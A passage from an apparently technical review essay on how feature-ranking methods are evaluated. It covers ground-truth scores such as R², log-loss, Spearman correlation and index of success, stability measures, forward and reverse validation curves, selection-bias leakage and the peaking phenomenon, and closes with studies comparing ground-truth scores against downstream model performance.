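Ranker A gets a ρ of 1 and B gets 0.86. But A's perfect result depends on giving all 46 irrelevant features exactly the same score, which few real rankers do. Adding a random millionth to each of those scores lowers A's ρ to 0.47, far below B's, even though A is still the better ranker. This happens because the 46 features are tied in the true ranking, and Spearman's formula counts any order among them as an error.

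For methods that return only ranks, Overschie proposes dividing the ranks by their sum and computing R² as if the results were importance scores. This has the same weakness. In the example, if tied features share their average rank in the ground truth, a ranking that puts the four relevant features on top and the rest in arbitrary order gets an R² of −2.5. Overschie also warns against comparing R² values from ranks with those from importance vectors, since ranks are whole numbers and can't match the truth as finely.

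Both measures work better when the ground truth orders almost all the features, as in a regression dataset where nearly every feature has its own coefficient. They work badly on the usual synthetic dataset with a few relevant features and a lot of noise.

### Precision among the top features

Precision among the top k is the share of the k highest-ranked features that are relevant. The natural choice for k is r, the true number of relevant features. At that cutoff, precision equals recall, the share of relevant features found. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) used this cutoff as a reference, comparing three selection algorithms built on random forest importance scores with a fictional one that is given the true number of relevant features, ten, and selects the top ten. In practice r is unknown, so the comparison helps to distinguish a bad ranking from a bad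 cutoff.

Ranker A's precision among the top four is 1. Ranker B fills the first three places correctly and has 47 features tied for fourth, so its expected precision is 0.76 if it breaks the tie at random. But if a generator puts the relevant features in the first columns and the software breaks ties by column order, the missing relevant feature takes fourth place and B's precision is also 1.

Here are the scores for both rankers, together with those for an all-equal vector and for the true weights:

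| Score | Ranker A | Ranker B | All equal | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separability | 0.033 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.86 | undefined | 1 |
| Precision in top 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 1 |

Only R² prefers B.

As with Madelon, the score also depends on whether redundant features count as correct. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (2022) tested standard methods on a dataset called ANDOR, which has four relevant features along with redundant, correlated and irrelevant ones. The methods distinguished relevant features from irrelevant ones fairly well but struggled to distinguish them from redundant and correlated ones. In one case only one of the top four features was correct, giving a precision of 0.25, which would be the same whether the other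 three were noise or near-perfect substitutes.

Jong and colleagues count substitutes for relevant features as correct. In half of their datasets, they replace r irrelevant features with random linear combinations of the r relevant ones. Any r of these 2r features contain all the information, so a ranking gets full credit once any r of them have appeared. In one setting with 100 features, ten relevant ones and 50 examples, the typical worst rank of a relevant feature was 33rd without redundant features and 10th, the best possible, with them. Part of that improvement comes from counting more features as correct.

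### Scores for a selected subset

Some methods return only a subset of the features. Overschie evaluates these by accuracy, the share of features correctly labelled as selected or not selected. Accuracy is a poor choice when most features are irrelevant. In the example, selecting nothing is 92% accurate, and selecting Ranker B's three features is 98% accurate. Ranker A gets 8% with a threshold of zero, which selects all 50 features, and 100% with a threshold at the mean score of 0.02, which selects exactly the four relevant ones.

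The index of success, which Bolón-Canedo and colleagues used in their review of synthetic data, handles the two kinds of error separately. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) gives it as

Suc = Rₛ/Rₜ − α · Iₛ/Iₜ, with α = min(½, Rₜ/Iₜ).

Rₛ and Iₛ are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant features selected, and Rₜ and Iₜ are the numbers available. The factor α penalizes missing a relevant feature more than including an irrelevant one, because a downstream model can often learn to ignore a useless column but can't recover information that has been removed.

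In the example, α is 4/46, or 0.087. Missing one relevant feature lowers the score by 0.25, and including an irrelevant one lowers it by 0.0019. One miss therefore lowers the score as much as 132 false inclusions, but the dataset has only 46 irrelevant features. As a result, selecting every feature scores 0.91, higher than the 0.75 Ranker B gets for selecting three relevant features and no irrelevant ones. Whenever α equals Rₜ/Iₜ and the square of the number of relevant features is smaller than the number of irrelevant ones, selecting every feature scores higher than selecting all but one of the relevant features and nothing else. The neural network paper's synthetic datasets have 500 features, of which at most five are relevant. Where five are relevant, selecting all 500 would score 0.99.

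In that paper the problem doesn't arise for full rankings, because a ranking scores 1 only if all the relevant features come first. For subsets, the index is useful only if the methods being compared select similar numbers of features. This form of the index also doesn't account for redundancy. *BELIEF* (2018), which introduces a selection method meant to avoid redundant features, uses a version of the score that penalises them as well.

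### Can the magnitude-based scores be repaired?

Overschie knew that R² and log-loss favour rankers that score irrelevant features close to zero, and suspected that this was why two rankers had a low R² even though their features worked well in downstream models. The report suggests two changes for future work.

One is to normalise with softmax instead of dividing by the sum. Softmax turns raw scores aᵢ into

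ŵᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Softmax allows negative raw scores, which is why Overschie proposed it. It also keeps every weight above zero, at least in exact arithmetic, so log-loss would rarely need clipping. But the result depends on the units. With the example's weights written as fractions, applying softmax to both the true and the estimated weights gives an R² of 0.22 for Ranker A and 0.60 for B, almost the same as before. With the same weights written as percentages, so that 0.05 becomes 5, R² is 0.89 for A and 0.64 for B, and A wins instead. Dividing by the sum gives the same result in either unit. Softmax also treats a coefficient of −2 as less important than a coefficient of 0, although a strong negative effect is just as useful for prediction as a strong positive one. For linear models, someone would still have to take absolute values first.

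The other suggestion is to count relevant features more heavily in the score. This would do little for Ranker A, because 92% of its squared error already comes from the four relevant features, which it weighted at 0.05 each instead of 0.25. Since its weights must add up to one, weighting the relevant features too low also means weighting the irrelevant ones too high.

Replacing R² with the ordinary correlation between the true and estimated weights would help more. A's scores are a multiple of the true weights plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so A gets 1, while B gets 0.86. The idea is old, as Overschie's overview of earlier papers lists a correlation coefficient as the measure in Kononenko's 1994 paper on ReliefF. It only partly fixes the problem, because squaring the scores can still change the correlation when they take more than two different values.

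Whether A's thin spread of importance across the noise features matters depends on how its scores are used. It does no harm to someone who only wants the best four features for a model. But A assigns 80% of the total importance to noise, so a doctor who read its scores as shares of influence would be badly misled. R² measures a fault that matters to the doctor but not to someone choosing features, so I expect order-based scores to predict downstream performance better than R² does.

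### Stability is a separate property

Each of these scores applies to one ranking of one dataset. A slightly different sample may give a different ranking, so researchers often repeat the ranking and scoring on bootstrap resamples, which they make by drawing rows at random with replacement. Overschie used 25 resamples for each ranker and dataset and averaged the scores. Resampling also shows the ranking's stability, meaning how little it changes from one resample to another.

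For importance vectors, Overschie measures the variance of each feature's weight across the B resamples,

Var(ŵᵢ) = Σ_b (ŵ_{b,i} − mean of ŵᵢ)² / (B − 1),

and adds up the variances. This depends on scale in the same way as R². Mixing a ranker's vector with 87% equal weights, as in Ranker A, cuts its variance by more than 98%, and a ranker that always gives every feature the same score is perfectly stable. Overschie also suggests dividing each variance by the feature's true weight, in order to penalise instability in relevant features more. But dividing does the opposite, since it gives the largest multiplier to the least relevant features, and it is impossible for irrelevant ones, whose true weight is zero. Multiplying by the true weight would achieve the stated aim.

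For subsets, Overschie recommends a measure that Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed in 2018:

Φ = 1 − [ (1/p) Σσᵢ² ] / [ (k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p) ]

Here σᵢ² is the variance of a feature's selected-or-not label across the resamples, and k̄ is the average number of selected features. The denominator is the variance to expect if each resample selected features at random. The measure has five properties that its inventors consider necessary:

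- It is defined even when the subsets differ in size.
- It falls steadily as the selections vary more.
- Its limits do not depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum of 1 only if all the subsets are identical.
- It corrects for chance, so random selection gets about 0.

Correction for chance matters when subsets are large. Two sets of 45 features chosen at random from 50 must share at least 40, so sharing 40 is not evidence of real agreement.

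For rankings, *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* averages the distance between every pair of resampled rankings. The paper uses the Canberra distance,

Σ |rank_A(i) − rank_B(i)| / (rank_A(i) + rank_B(i)),

which gives more weight to changes near the top. Swapping the features in places 1 and 2 adds 0.67, and swapping those in places 49 and 50 adds only 0.02. Spearman's correlation would treat the two swaps as equally serious. To examine only the top i places, the paper counts every lower rank as i + 1, and it divides the result by the distance expected between random rankings.

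None of these measures uses the ground truth, so a ranker that selects the same four noise features every time gets a perfect Φ of 1. Suppose Ranker B misses the same relevant feature in every resample, while Ranker C also misses one per resample but misses each of the four equally often. Both have an average R² of 0.64, but B has a Φ of 1 and C has about 0.73, so B looks more reliable. If we average the importance vectors over the resamples before scoring them, however, C's errors cancel out. Its average vector gives each relevant feature 0.25, for an R² of 1, while B's R² stays at 0.64.

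Jong and colleagues use this effect to build better rankings by combining many rankings through a majority vote on each pair of features. If each of T independent rankings orders a pair correctly with probability ½ + ε, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2ε²T). For 200 rankings that are each right 60% of the time, this is less than 2%. If each ranking is right only 40% of the time, the vote will almost certainly choose the wrong order. The bound assumes independent rankings, so it is optimistic for bootstrap resamples, which share the chance patterns of the one dataset they come from.

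## What does model performance over growing feature subsets show?

Training a downstream model on only one set of top-ranked features gives a result that depends on the chosen cutoff. A validation curve instead plots the model's held-out performance against k, the number of top-ranked features used.

### Building the curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
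2. Rank the features using the training part only.
3. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, train a downstream model on the k top-ranked features and measure its performance on the test part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on resamples of the training part, and average the curves point by point.

Overschie used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, with 25 bootstrap resamples. The curves stop at 50 features, or earlier if the dataset has fewer. Each downstream model was either a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), which predicts from the five most similar training examples. Performance means accuracy for classification and R² for regression.

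Testing models over growing feature subsets takes a lot of computing. On Synclf hard, which has 50 features, one ranker needs 25 × 50 = 1,250 downstream models of each kind. For 12 rankers and both kinds of model, that makes 30,000 models for this one dataset, whereas the ground-truth scores need only 300 ranker runs. The whole experiment, with 12 rankers and 22 datasets, took 7,682 hours of processing time.

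The 25 resamples vary only the training data. Every model for a given dataset is tested on the same examples, so the spread between resamples understates the uncertainty. If a ranker had several runs on the same dataset, Overschie kept the one with the best average score, which slightly favours rankers with more than one run.

### Why ranking has to come after the split

Ranking the features on all the data before splitting it to test the models lets information about the test examples into the ranking. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed how large the resulting error can be. One of their datasets had 2,000 gene measurements for each of 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They shuffled the labels at random, so that no gene could predict them, and selected genes by recursive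 feature elimination with a support vector machine (SVM).

Selecting the genes on all the samples and cross-validating only the classifier gave an estimated error close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with eight. Repeating the selection inside each round of cross-validation gave an estimate of 40% to 45%. Guessing each class as often as it occurs would give an error of 46%.

The false success comes from chance correlations. With 2,000 independent genes and 62 samples, the largest would be around 0.45. A ranker that uses all the samples picks genes whose chance correlations also hold in the test samples.

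The bias was smaller with the real labels but still large enough to mislead. Fisher's discriminant, a linear classifier, seemed to have an error of 6.5% with three genes, but the corrected error levelled off at about 15% with more than seven genes. On a leukaemia dataset, the apparent error was zero with three genes, and the corrected error was about 5%.

Leakage can also change which ranker looks best, because a ranker that fits noise more closely gains more from it. The risk is greatest with many features and few examples. Synclf hard has 10,000 examples and 50 features, so chance correlations are only about 0.01 and ranking before the split would make little difference. Overschie's software avoids the problem by splitting the data before it runs any ranker.

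With cross-validation, each fold gets its own ranking, and on gene data these rankings may share only a few top genes. The curve therefore evaluates the ranking method, not a single list of genes.

### Starting from the bottom of the ranking

A validation curve can look excellent even if the ranker puts some relevant features last. Once the model has enough good features, the missing ones may add too little to notice. *An Evaluation Method for Feature Rankings* (Slavkov, 2012) therefore pairs the usual curve, forward feature addition, with reverse feature addition, which starts with the lowest-ranked feature and adds the others from the bottom up. If the ranking is good, accuracy on the reverse curve stays near chance until the model gets the top features. An early rise means that the ranker ranked useful features near the bottom.

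The forward and reverse curves can favour different rankers. *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* compares recursive feature elimination with an SVM to ReliefF on mll, a gene-expression dataset with 72 samples and 12,533 features. Recursive feature elimination had the better forward curve, which means it put more of the strongest genes first. But its reverse curve rose much earlier than ReliefF's, so it had also ranked some quite relevant genes near the bottom.

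When a ranking puts near-duplicates of its top features at the bottom, the reverse curve rises early. That placement is right if the goal is the smallest sufficient set, but a fault if the goal is to find all the relevant features. Slavkov, Petković and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Score for Assessing the Quality of Feature Rankings*, treat finding all the relevant features as the purpose of ranking, and the reverse curve fits that purpose.

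Both curves need a baseline, because if almost any ten features predict well, every ranker will have a high forward curve. A random ranking shows how much of the performance comes from the dataset alone. Its expected curve is the same in both directions, since the top i features and the bottom i are both random sets of i features. Computing the curve exactly would mean training a model on every subset, and 100 features have about 10²⁹ subsets of size 50. Slavkov and colleagues averaged the curves of 100 random rankings instead.

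They summarise a ranker by how far its forward curve lies above the random curve and its reverse curve below it. With equal weight on all n points, the random curve cancels out and the score, called the error curve average, is

ECA = (1/2n) Σᵢ [F(i) − R(i)],

where F(i) and R(i) are the accuracies with the top i and the bottom i features. On mll, ReliefF scored 0.355 and the SVM method 0.281, so ReliefF's better reverse curve outweighed its worse forward one.

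A score near zero means the ranking is no better than random. Random forest importance scored below zero on six of the 28 datasets. On the waveform dataset it scored −0.190, while the other three rankers scored between 0.180 and 0.210. Slavkov and colleagues found that in such cases its rankings were the inverse of the others. Scores so similar in size but opposite in sign look more like the result of a sorting error than a weak method, because a ranker that had found nothing would score near zero. A forward curve without a baseline would have shown only that the ranking was poor.

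Long curves can skip most subset sizes. *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* adds features one at a time up to 50, then five at a time up to 500, and then a twentieth of the total at a time. This gives about 160 points for 12,625 genes. Each point still requires 100 models, because the study repeats ten-fold cross-validation ten times.

### Why the curve rises

Even with a perfect ranking and an ideal classifier, the rise can be uneven. The *single* dataset has three features that each equal the target 80% of the time, followed by three at 70% and three at 60%. Slavkov and colleagues describe the redundant copies as separately generated, each with its own random errors, so they work like repeated measurements. The best possible accuracy is then:

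| Top-ranked features used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 90.8% |

The second feature doesn't improve performance because, when it disagrees with the first, either is equally likely to be right. The third breaks the tie. The fourth is too weak to change the prediction when the first three split two to one, but the fourth and fifth together can change it. A flat stretch in a validation curve doesn't prove that the ranker has put an irrelevant feature there.

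### Why it often falls again

On Synclf hard, accuracy with ReliefF's ranking rises up to four features and then gradually declines. Overschie concludes that ReliefF put all four informative features in its top four in most resamples. Most other rankers' curves also peak at four features, and a few peak slightly later.

Every feature added after the fourth is noise. This makes k-NN perform worse because noise comes to dominate the distances between examples. Each noise feature with a variance of one adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two examples, so all 46 together add about 92, with a standard deviation of 19. Neighbouring cluster centres are 1.6 apart, which adds only 2.56. The nearest neighbours are therefore mostly examples that happen to have similar noise. A decision tree can ignore a noise feature, but deep in the tree, where a branch may contain only a few examples,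 one of the 46 will often happen to separate them best.

Adding a feature never increases the error of an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) proves this for two classes and independent binary features. The decline occurs because the probabilities must be estimated from a limited sample. Researchers call it the peaking phenomenon, or the Hughes phenomenon after a 1968 analysis by Hughes.

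Hughes averaged accuracy over all possible two-class problems with a given number of distinct measurement values. With a fixed number of training examples, average accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of values grew. According to the pattern recognition site 37steps, Hughes's larger problems were not made by adding a feature to the smaller ones, so his model can't explain the peaking seen in practice.

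*A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) gives an example without that flaw. It has two equally common classes and any number of independent, normally distributed features with a variance of one. Feature i has a mean of 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other. Every feature is relevant, and the features are already ordered from most to least informative.

If the means are known, the best classifier adds up xᵢ/√i over all the features and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. With d features its error is

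P = Q(√H_d), with H_d = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d,

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. H_d grows without limit, so the error approaches zero.

Now suppose that the classifier has to estimate the means from N training examples. Each estimate has an error with variance 1/N. The sum has the same average as before, but its variance rises from H_d to (1 + 1/N)H_d + d/N, and the error becomes approximately

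P ≈ Q( H_d / √((1 + 1/N)H_d + d/N) ).

For large d, the numerator grows only as fast as the logarithm of d, while the denominator grows as fast as its square root. The ratio shrinks to zero and the error approaches one half, the same as tossing a coin. For 50 training examples the formulas give:

| Features | Error, means known | Error, means estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
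| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 25.0% |

With estimated means, the error is lowest at about 85 features, but with 500 training examples it is lowest at about 700. The number of features at the peak of a validation curve therefore doesn't generally equal the number of relevant features. It did on Synclf hard because the features there go from clearly useful to pure noise. If relevance fades gradually, the peak depends on the amount of data, and the ranker may be right about many features beyond the peak.

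### Which models avoid the decline

Extra features hurt some models more than others. Roughly speaking, performance starts to fall sooner for more complex classifiers and later when there is more training data, according to *Supervised Classification* (2017).

37steps tested three linear classifiers on Trunk's problem with 25 examples per class. The performance of all three peaked and then fell as features were added. The simplest, which assigns each example to the class with the nearest mean, beat Fisher's discriminant and a linear SVM at every number of features. The error of Fisher's discriminant also spiked at exactly 50 features, which equals the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that some feature curves are more complex than a U, a behaviour now known as double descent. A dip in a validation curve may therefore come from the downstream model rather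 than from poorly ranked features.

Peaking largely disappears if the model gives weak features little weight. When 37steps shrank the later features in Trunk's problem, performance no longer declined. The lasso does something similar by setting many coefficients to zero. SVMs can also be quite resistant to peaking on real data. On the colon and leukaemia data, Ambroise and McLachlan found that the corrected error of a linear SVM hardly changed as the full set of genes was reduced to about 64, and rose sharply only below that.

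Useless features can lower the performance of even random forests, which have a reputation for coping well with them. *Rapid, Machine-Learned Resource Allocation* (2011) describes a random forest that picks out gamma-ray bursts for follow-up by telescope. Adding even a few random features noticeably lowered its cross-validated performance. 37steps argues that no classifier can completely prevent peaking, since a weak feature may always look good by chance in one dataset.

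A noise-resistant model is useful in practice, but it is a less sensitive test of a ranking because its performance stays flat whether the next feature added is noise or a near-duplicate of an earlier one.

### Reducing the curve to one number

With hundreds of curves to compare, Overschie reduces each to its mean validation score,

M = (1/K) Σₖ s(k), with K = min(p, 50),

where s(k) is the performance with the top k of p features. This is almost the same as the area under the curve divided by its width. The difference is that the area counts the first and last points half as much as the others, which hardly matters with 50 points but can matter with four, as in the Iris dataset. On Madelon, M covers only the top 50 of 500 features, so any relevant feature below rank 50 has no effect on it.

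Since some datasets are harder than others, Overschie divides each M by the highest M that any ranker achieved on the same dataset. This relative performance is 1 for the best ranker, but a useless ranker can score well above 0. On a dataset with three balanced classes, where chance accuracy is 1/3, a ranker whose features never beat chance gets 0.42 if the best M is 0.80. The ratio also changes whenever someone adds a better ranker to the comparison, and it makes little sense for regression if R² is negative. Subtracting the random ranking's M from both M values before dividing would put useless rankers near zero.

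A more serious weakness is that the mean dilutes the errors that matter most. Suppose a ranker puts a relevant feature in eighth place instead of fourth, and that leaving it out lowers accuracy by 0.10. Only the models with four, five, six and seven features are less accurate, so the mean over 50 points falls by just 4 × 0.10/50 = 0.008. On a dataset with ten features, the same mistake would lower the mean by 0.04.

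Most of the 50 points are of little use for judging the ranker. If a ranker puts the four informative features first on Synclf hard, the other 46 points mainly measure how well the downstream model tolerates noise.

Slavkov and colleagues tried four ways of weighting the points of their curves, including weights of 1/k, which emphasise small subsets. With the 1/k weights, the delayed feature lowers the score by 0.017 instead of 0.008. When they gradually added noise to a true ranking, all four weightings tracked the damage about equally well, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. But telling two fairly good rankers apart is harder than this test, in which the noise ranged from 5% to 100% of the features and results were averaged over 100 rankings at each level.

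Made-up curves illustrate how the delay affects other summaries. Suppose accuracy is 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 with the first four features, and then falls by 0.002 with each noise feature. With the second ranker, which has the delayed feature, accuracy is 0.10 lower at k = 4 to 7.

| Summary | Relevant features ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 | Relevant features ranked 1, 2, 3, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean validation score | 0.745 | 0.737 |
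| Mean weighted by 1/k | 0.688 | 0.671 |
| Peak | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Score at k = 4 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Score at k = 10 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Smallest k that reaches 0.78 | 4 | 8 |

Peak accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who will tune k anyway, but it barely reflects the delay. It is also too optimistic if the same test data are used both to choose k and to report the accuracy, which is another form of leakage. Choosing k on separate validation data avoids this.

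The score at a fixed k shows the full loss of 0.10 at k = 4 and no loss at k = 10. On real data, a budget may set k, for example if a diagnostic test can measure only ten genes.

The most direct measure of the delay is the smallest k at which a ranker's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best accuracy that either ranker achieves. Using each ranker's own peak would favor a ranker that finds no relevant features, since it reaches its low peak almost at once. The tolerance has to be larger than the noise in the curve. With 2,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.009, so with a tolerance of 0.005 the smallest k could change by several features by chance alone.

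## Do ground-truth scores and model performance agree when both are measured?

Two studies found some agreement, but neither measured how closely a ranker's ground-truth score predicts the performance of its downstream models. In 2021, Overschie ran a dozen rankers on synthetic data and compared their ground-truth scores with the performance of downstream models. *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* starts from a correct ranking, damages it by a known amount and checks whether the models get worse.

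### Twelve rankers on 22 datasets

Overschie hypothesised that R-squared and log-loss can predict downstream performance, which would let people compare rankers without training thousands of models. The 12 rankers include a single decision tree, XGBoost (a boosted-tree method), TabNet (a neural network for tables), and simple filters such as mutual information. All 12 handle classification, and seven also handle regression. Of the 22 datasets, 14 are for classification and eight for regression. Each ranker ran on 25 resamples per dataset. The downstream models were decision trees for both tasks and nearest-neighbour classifiers for classification only.

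On Synclf hard, which has four relevant features and 46 noise features, ReliefF had an average R-squared of 0.696 and an average log-loss of 0.175. These scores hardly varied between resamples, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.003. The averages are consistent with an importance of about 0.12 for each relevant feature and 0.011 for each noise feature, which would give noise about half the total importance. Yet ReliefF ranked the four relevant features highest in most resamples, so even a perfect ranker, with an R-squared of 1, could hardly have given the downstream models better features.

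Overschie compared ReliefF with four other rankers on this dataset. According to the project's public dashboard, *Final results*, they were:

- MultiSURF, a relative of ReliefF
- FeatBoost, which selects features by boosting
- Infinite Selection, a filter that scores features using a graph of their relationships
- Stability Selection, which counts how often a model selects each feature across many subsamples.

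R-squared and log-loss both put the five rankers in the same order as their mean validation scores with a decision tree. Overschie notes that the differences were very small.

Across all the synthetic classification datasets, the agreement was much weaker. Overschie writes that R-squared and the mean validation scores "correlate slightly". The decision tree and ReliefF did well on both. FeatBoost and Infinite Selection had high mean validation scores on the Synclf datasets but poor R-squared and log-loss.

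This is compatible with the perfect match on Synclf hard, even though both rankers were among the five. Two lists can have the same order when the gaps between their entries are very different. FeatBoost could rank below ReliefF on both measures, with a much lower R-squared but models that are almost as good. Someone choosing between the two by R-squared would then pick the better one but greatly overestimate how much the choice matters.

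Overschie's explanation is that FeatBoost and Infinite Selection often give irrelevant features scores well above zero, which lowers R-squared even if the order is correct. The effect seemed stronger for R-squared than for log-loss. Overschie concludes that the two metrics may not be ideal for comparing rankers directly, but could still be useful when only the importance values matter and no features will be selected.

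The dashboard also has charts of R-squared, log-loss and the mean validation score with a decision tree. *Final results* reports that the three measures "correlate pretty well" on Synclf medium, but that this is not always so, and gives Synclf very hard as the counterexample. Each of these charts shows nine runs.

### How strong is this evidence?

Overschie's report gives no correlation coefficient, so "slightly" is a judgment based on comparing coloured tables. The perfect match on Synclf hard is stronger evidence. Five rankers can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the rankers and dataset were not chosen because of the result.

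The report doesn't explain why it shows these five rankers. If nine were available, as on the other two datasets, there were 126 possible groups of five. Even if R-squared had nothing to do with model performance, we would expect about one of those groups to match perfectly by chance. I don't see any sign that Overschie picked this group because it matched, but with so many possible groups, we can't take the 1% at face value.

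Nine rankers are also too few to measure a correlation well. With nine pairs of scores, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level. Even then, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.93, so the ground-truth scores could predict model performance very well or hardly at all. The good agreement on Synclf medium and poor agreement on Synclf very hard could therefore reflect a real difference between the datasets, or just chance.

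The decision tree is another problem because it was both a ranker and a downstream model. A tree ranker favours features that trees can use, so its results may look too good when the downstream model is also a tree. Overschie noticed this and repeated the experiment with nearest neighbours, but the dashboard's correlation charts use the downstream tree. With so few rankers, a single one can change the correlation substantially. If eight rankers have a Spearman correlation of zero, adding a ninth that comes first on both measures raises it to 0.30.

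All the rankers ran at their default settings, which Overschie says completely invalidates some of them. Boruta, which compares features with shuffled copies of themselves, sometimes did worse than random, almost certainly because of a configuration problem. Default settings matter a lot for deciding which ranker is best, but less for whether the two measures agree, because a badly configured ranker is still a valid data point. It may make the agreement look stronger, though, since a ranker that fails completely scores badly on both measures. When a ranker had several runs, keeping only the one with the best mean validation score could also distort the comparison, because that score is one of the two measures.

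Each Synclf dataset is also a single draw from the generator. The published configuration for Synclf hard fixes the random seed at 0, and all 25 resamples come from that one draw. Another seed would change which of the informative features are most useful, so resampling the same 10,000 examples cannot show how much the result depends on the seed.

The Synreg regression datasets would have been a better test of R-squared because they have exact weights. Overschie includes the Synreg scores in an appendix but does not discuss whether they agree with model performance.

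The explanation for FeatBoost and Infinite Selection is plausible but untested. Calculating an order-based score such as AUC from the rankers' existing importance vectors would test it without training more models. If the explanation is right, both rankers should have a high AUC. An independent check would be particularly useful for FeatBoost, because Overschie and colleagues state on the software's page that fseval has early roots in the FeatBoost project, and two of them also helped develop FeatBoost. This doesn't make the explanation wrong, and Infinite Selection, which comes from a different group, shows the same pattern.

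### Damaging a correct ranking

*Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* avoids the shortage of rankers by generating its own rankings. It starts with the true relevances of the 100 features in each of the datasets *single*, *pair* and *combined*. It then replaces the relevances of a randomly chosen share of the features with random numbers between 0 and 1, and ranks all the features again. The shares are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100%, with 100 random rankings at each level. The paper uses support vector machines (SVMs) to compute the forward and reverse curves for these rankings.

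More noise gave worse curves in both directions. To check the damage independently, the paper also calculates the distance from the true ranking, defined as 1 minus the average Spearman correlation:

| Share of features with random relevance | *single* | *pair* | *combined* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
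| 100% | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

This is evidence that model performance responds to the quality of a ranking, but the errors introduced are large, even at the lowest level. The highest true relevance in these datasets is 0.278, so a feature with a random relevance has a 72% chance of ranking above every feature that kept its true one. In *combined*, 73 of the 100 features are irrelevant, so randomising five features puts an average of 2.6 irrelevant features above all the correctly scored relevant ones. Randomising 30% puts about 16 there. Two good rankers may differ by much less, for example by one weak feature in eighth place instead of fourth.

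Averaging 100 rankings at each noise level also hides how unreliable the result for one ranking may be. If the noise level explained only a quarter of the variation in model performance between individual rankings, the correlation would be 0.5. Averaging 100 rankings would cut the unexplained variance to a hundredth and raise the correlation between the noise level and the averages to about 0.99. The near-perfect correlations that Slavkov and colleagues found with averaged rankings are therefore compatible with a much weaker link for a single ranking, which is what someone gets when they apply a ranker to a dataset.

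The errors are also random, unlike those of most real rankers. A filter that scores features one at a time will miss every XOR pair on every run. Other rankers might consistently put near-copies of good features too high, which may do little harm to a model. Random errors don't have such patterns, so they can't show whether a ground-truth score penalises the errors that matter for prediction. The true order should also give the best possible curves on these datasets, which makes agreement between the score and model performance more likely. The experiment shows that models get worse when a ranking gets much worse, but not that a ground-truth score predicts which of several reasonable rankers will give the best model.

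### Four rankers under five learners

*Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* also compares four real rankers on *combined*. ReliefF came closest to the true ranking. Random forest importance separated relevant features from irrelevant ones but mixed up the order of the relevant ones. Information gain (a filter based on mutual information) and recursive feature elimination with a linear SVM found the single features but placed the XOR features more or less at random.

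The forward curves matched this order when the downstream model was a quadratic-kernel SVM or a nearest-neighbour classifier. ReliefF did best, random forest importance came a close second, and the other two were clearly worse. This is a better test than the random damage because the errors came from the rankers themselves. But with four rankers on one dataset, a random order would have a 1 in 12 chance of getting the top two right.

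The forward curves from the other three learners didn't separate the good rankings from the bad ones. Naive Bayes failed because it treats features as independent within each class, so it can't use an XOR pair, whose members provide no evidence on their own. All four rankers had found the single features, the only ones naive Bayes can use, so its accuracy was about the same with each ranker.

Decision trees and random forests failed on the forward curves too. The paper does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a tree takes the split with the largest immediate gain, and splitting on one feature in an XOR pair gains nothing until the tree has also split on the other. On the reverse curves, only naive Bayes failed, though the curves from single decision trees were quite unstable.

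This matters for the fseval results because most of Overschie's comparisons use a decision tree. The tree's performance did separate some rankers on Synclf hard, so it can be informative. But if a ground-truth score disagrees with the performance of one kind of model, that model may be unable to use the features that distinguish the rankings. The linear SVM used in recursive feature elimination had the same limitation when ranking features, and using another SVM as the downstream model didn't compensate for it.

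### Later studies measured both but did not correlate them

The two kinds of score already disagreed in *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (2013), which describes three synthetic datasets with 300 samples and 100 features each. On one of them, recursive feature elimination was the only method that found every relevant feature in every fold, but two methods based on a kernel measure of dependence led to more accurate models.

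Much larger comparisons appeared in 2026. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, tested 17 rankers for classification and 18 for regression. They focused on the conditional inference forest, which uses a statistical test to choose the feature for each split and only then looks for the best threshold. This stops it from favouring features that have many possible thresholds. Its position among the rankers depended heavily on the measure:

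| Measure | Classification (of 17) | Regression (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance on real data | 4th | 3rd |
| Share of top features that are informative, synthetic data | 8th | 10th |
| How often the top feature is informative, synthetic data | 12th | 15th |
| Share of top features that are informative or redundant, one synthetic dataset per task | 5th | tied 2nd |

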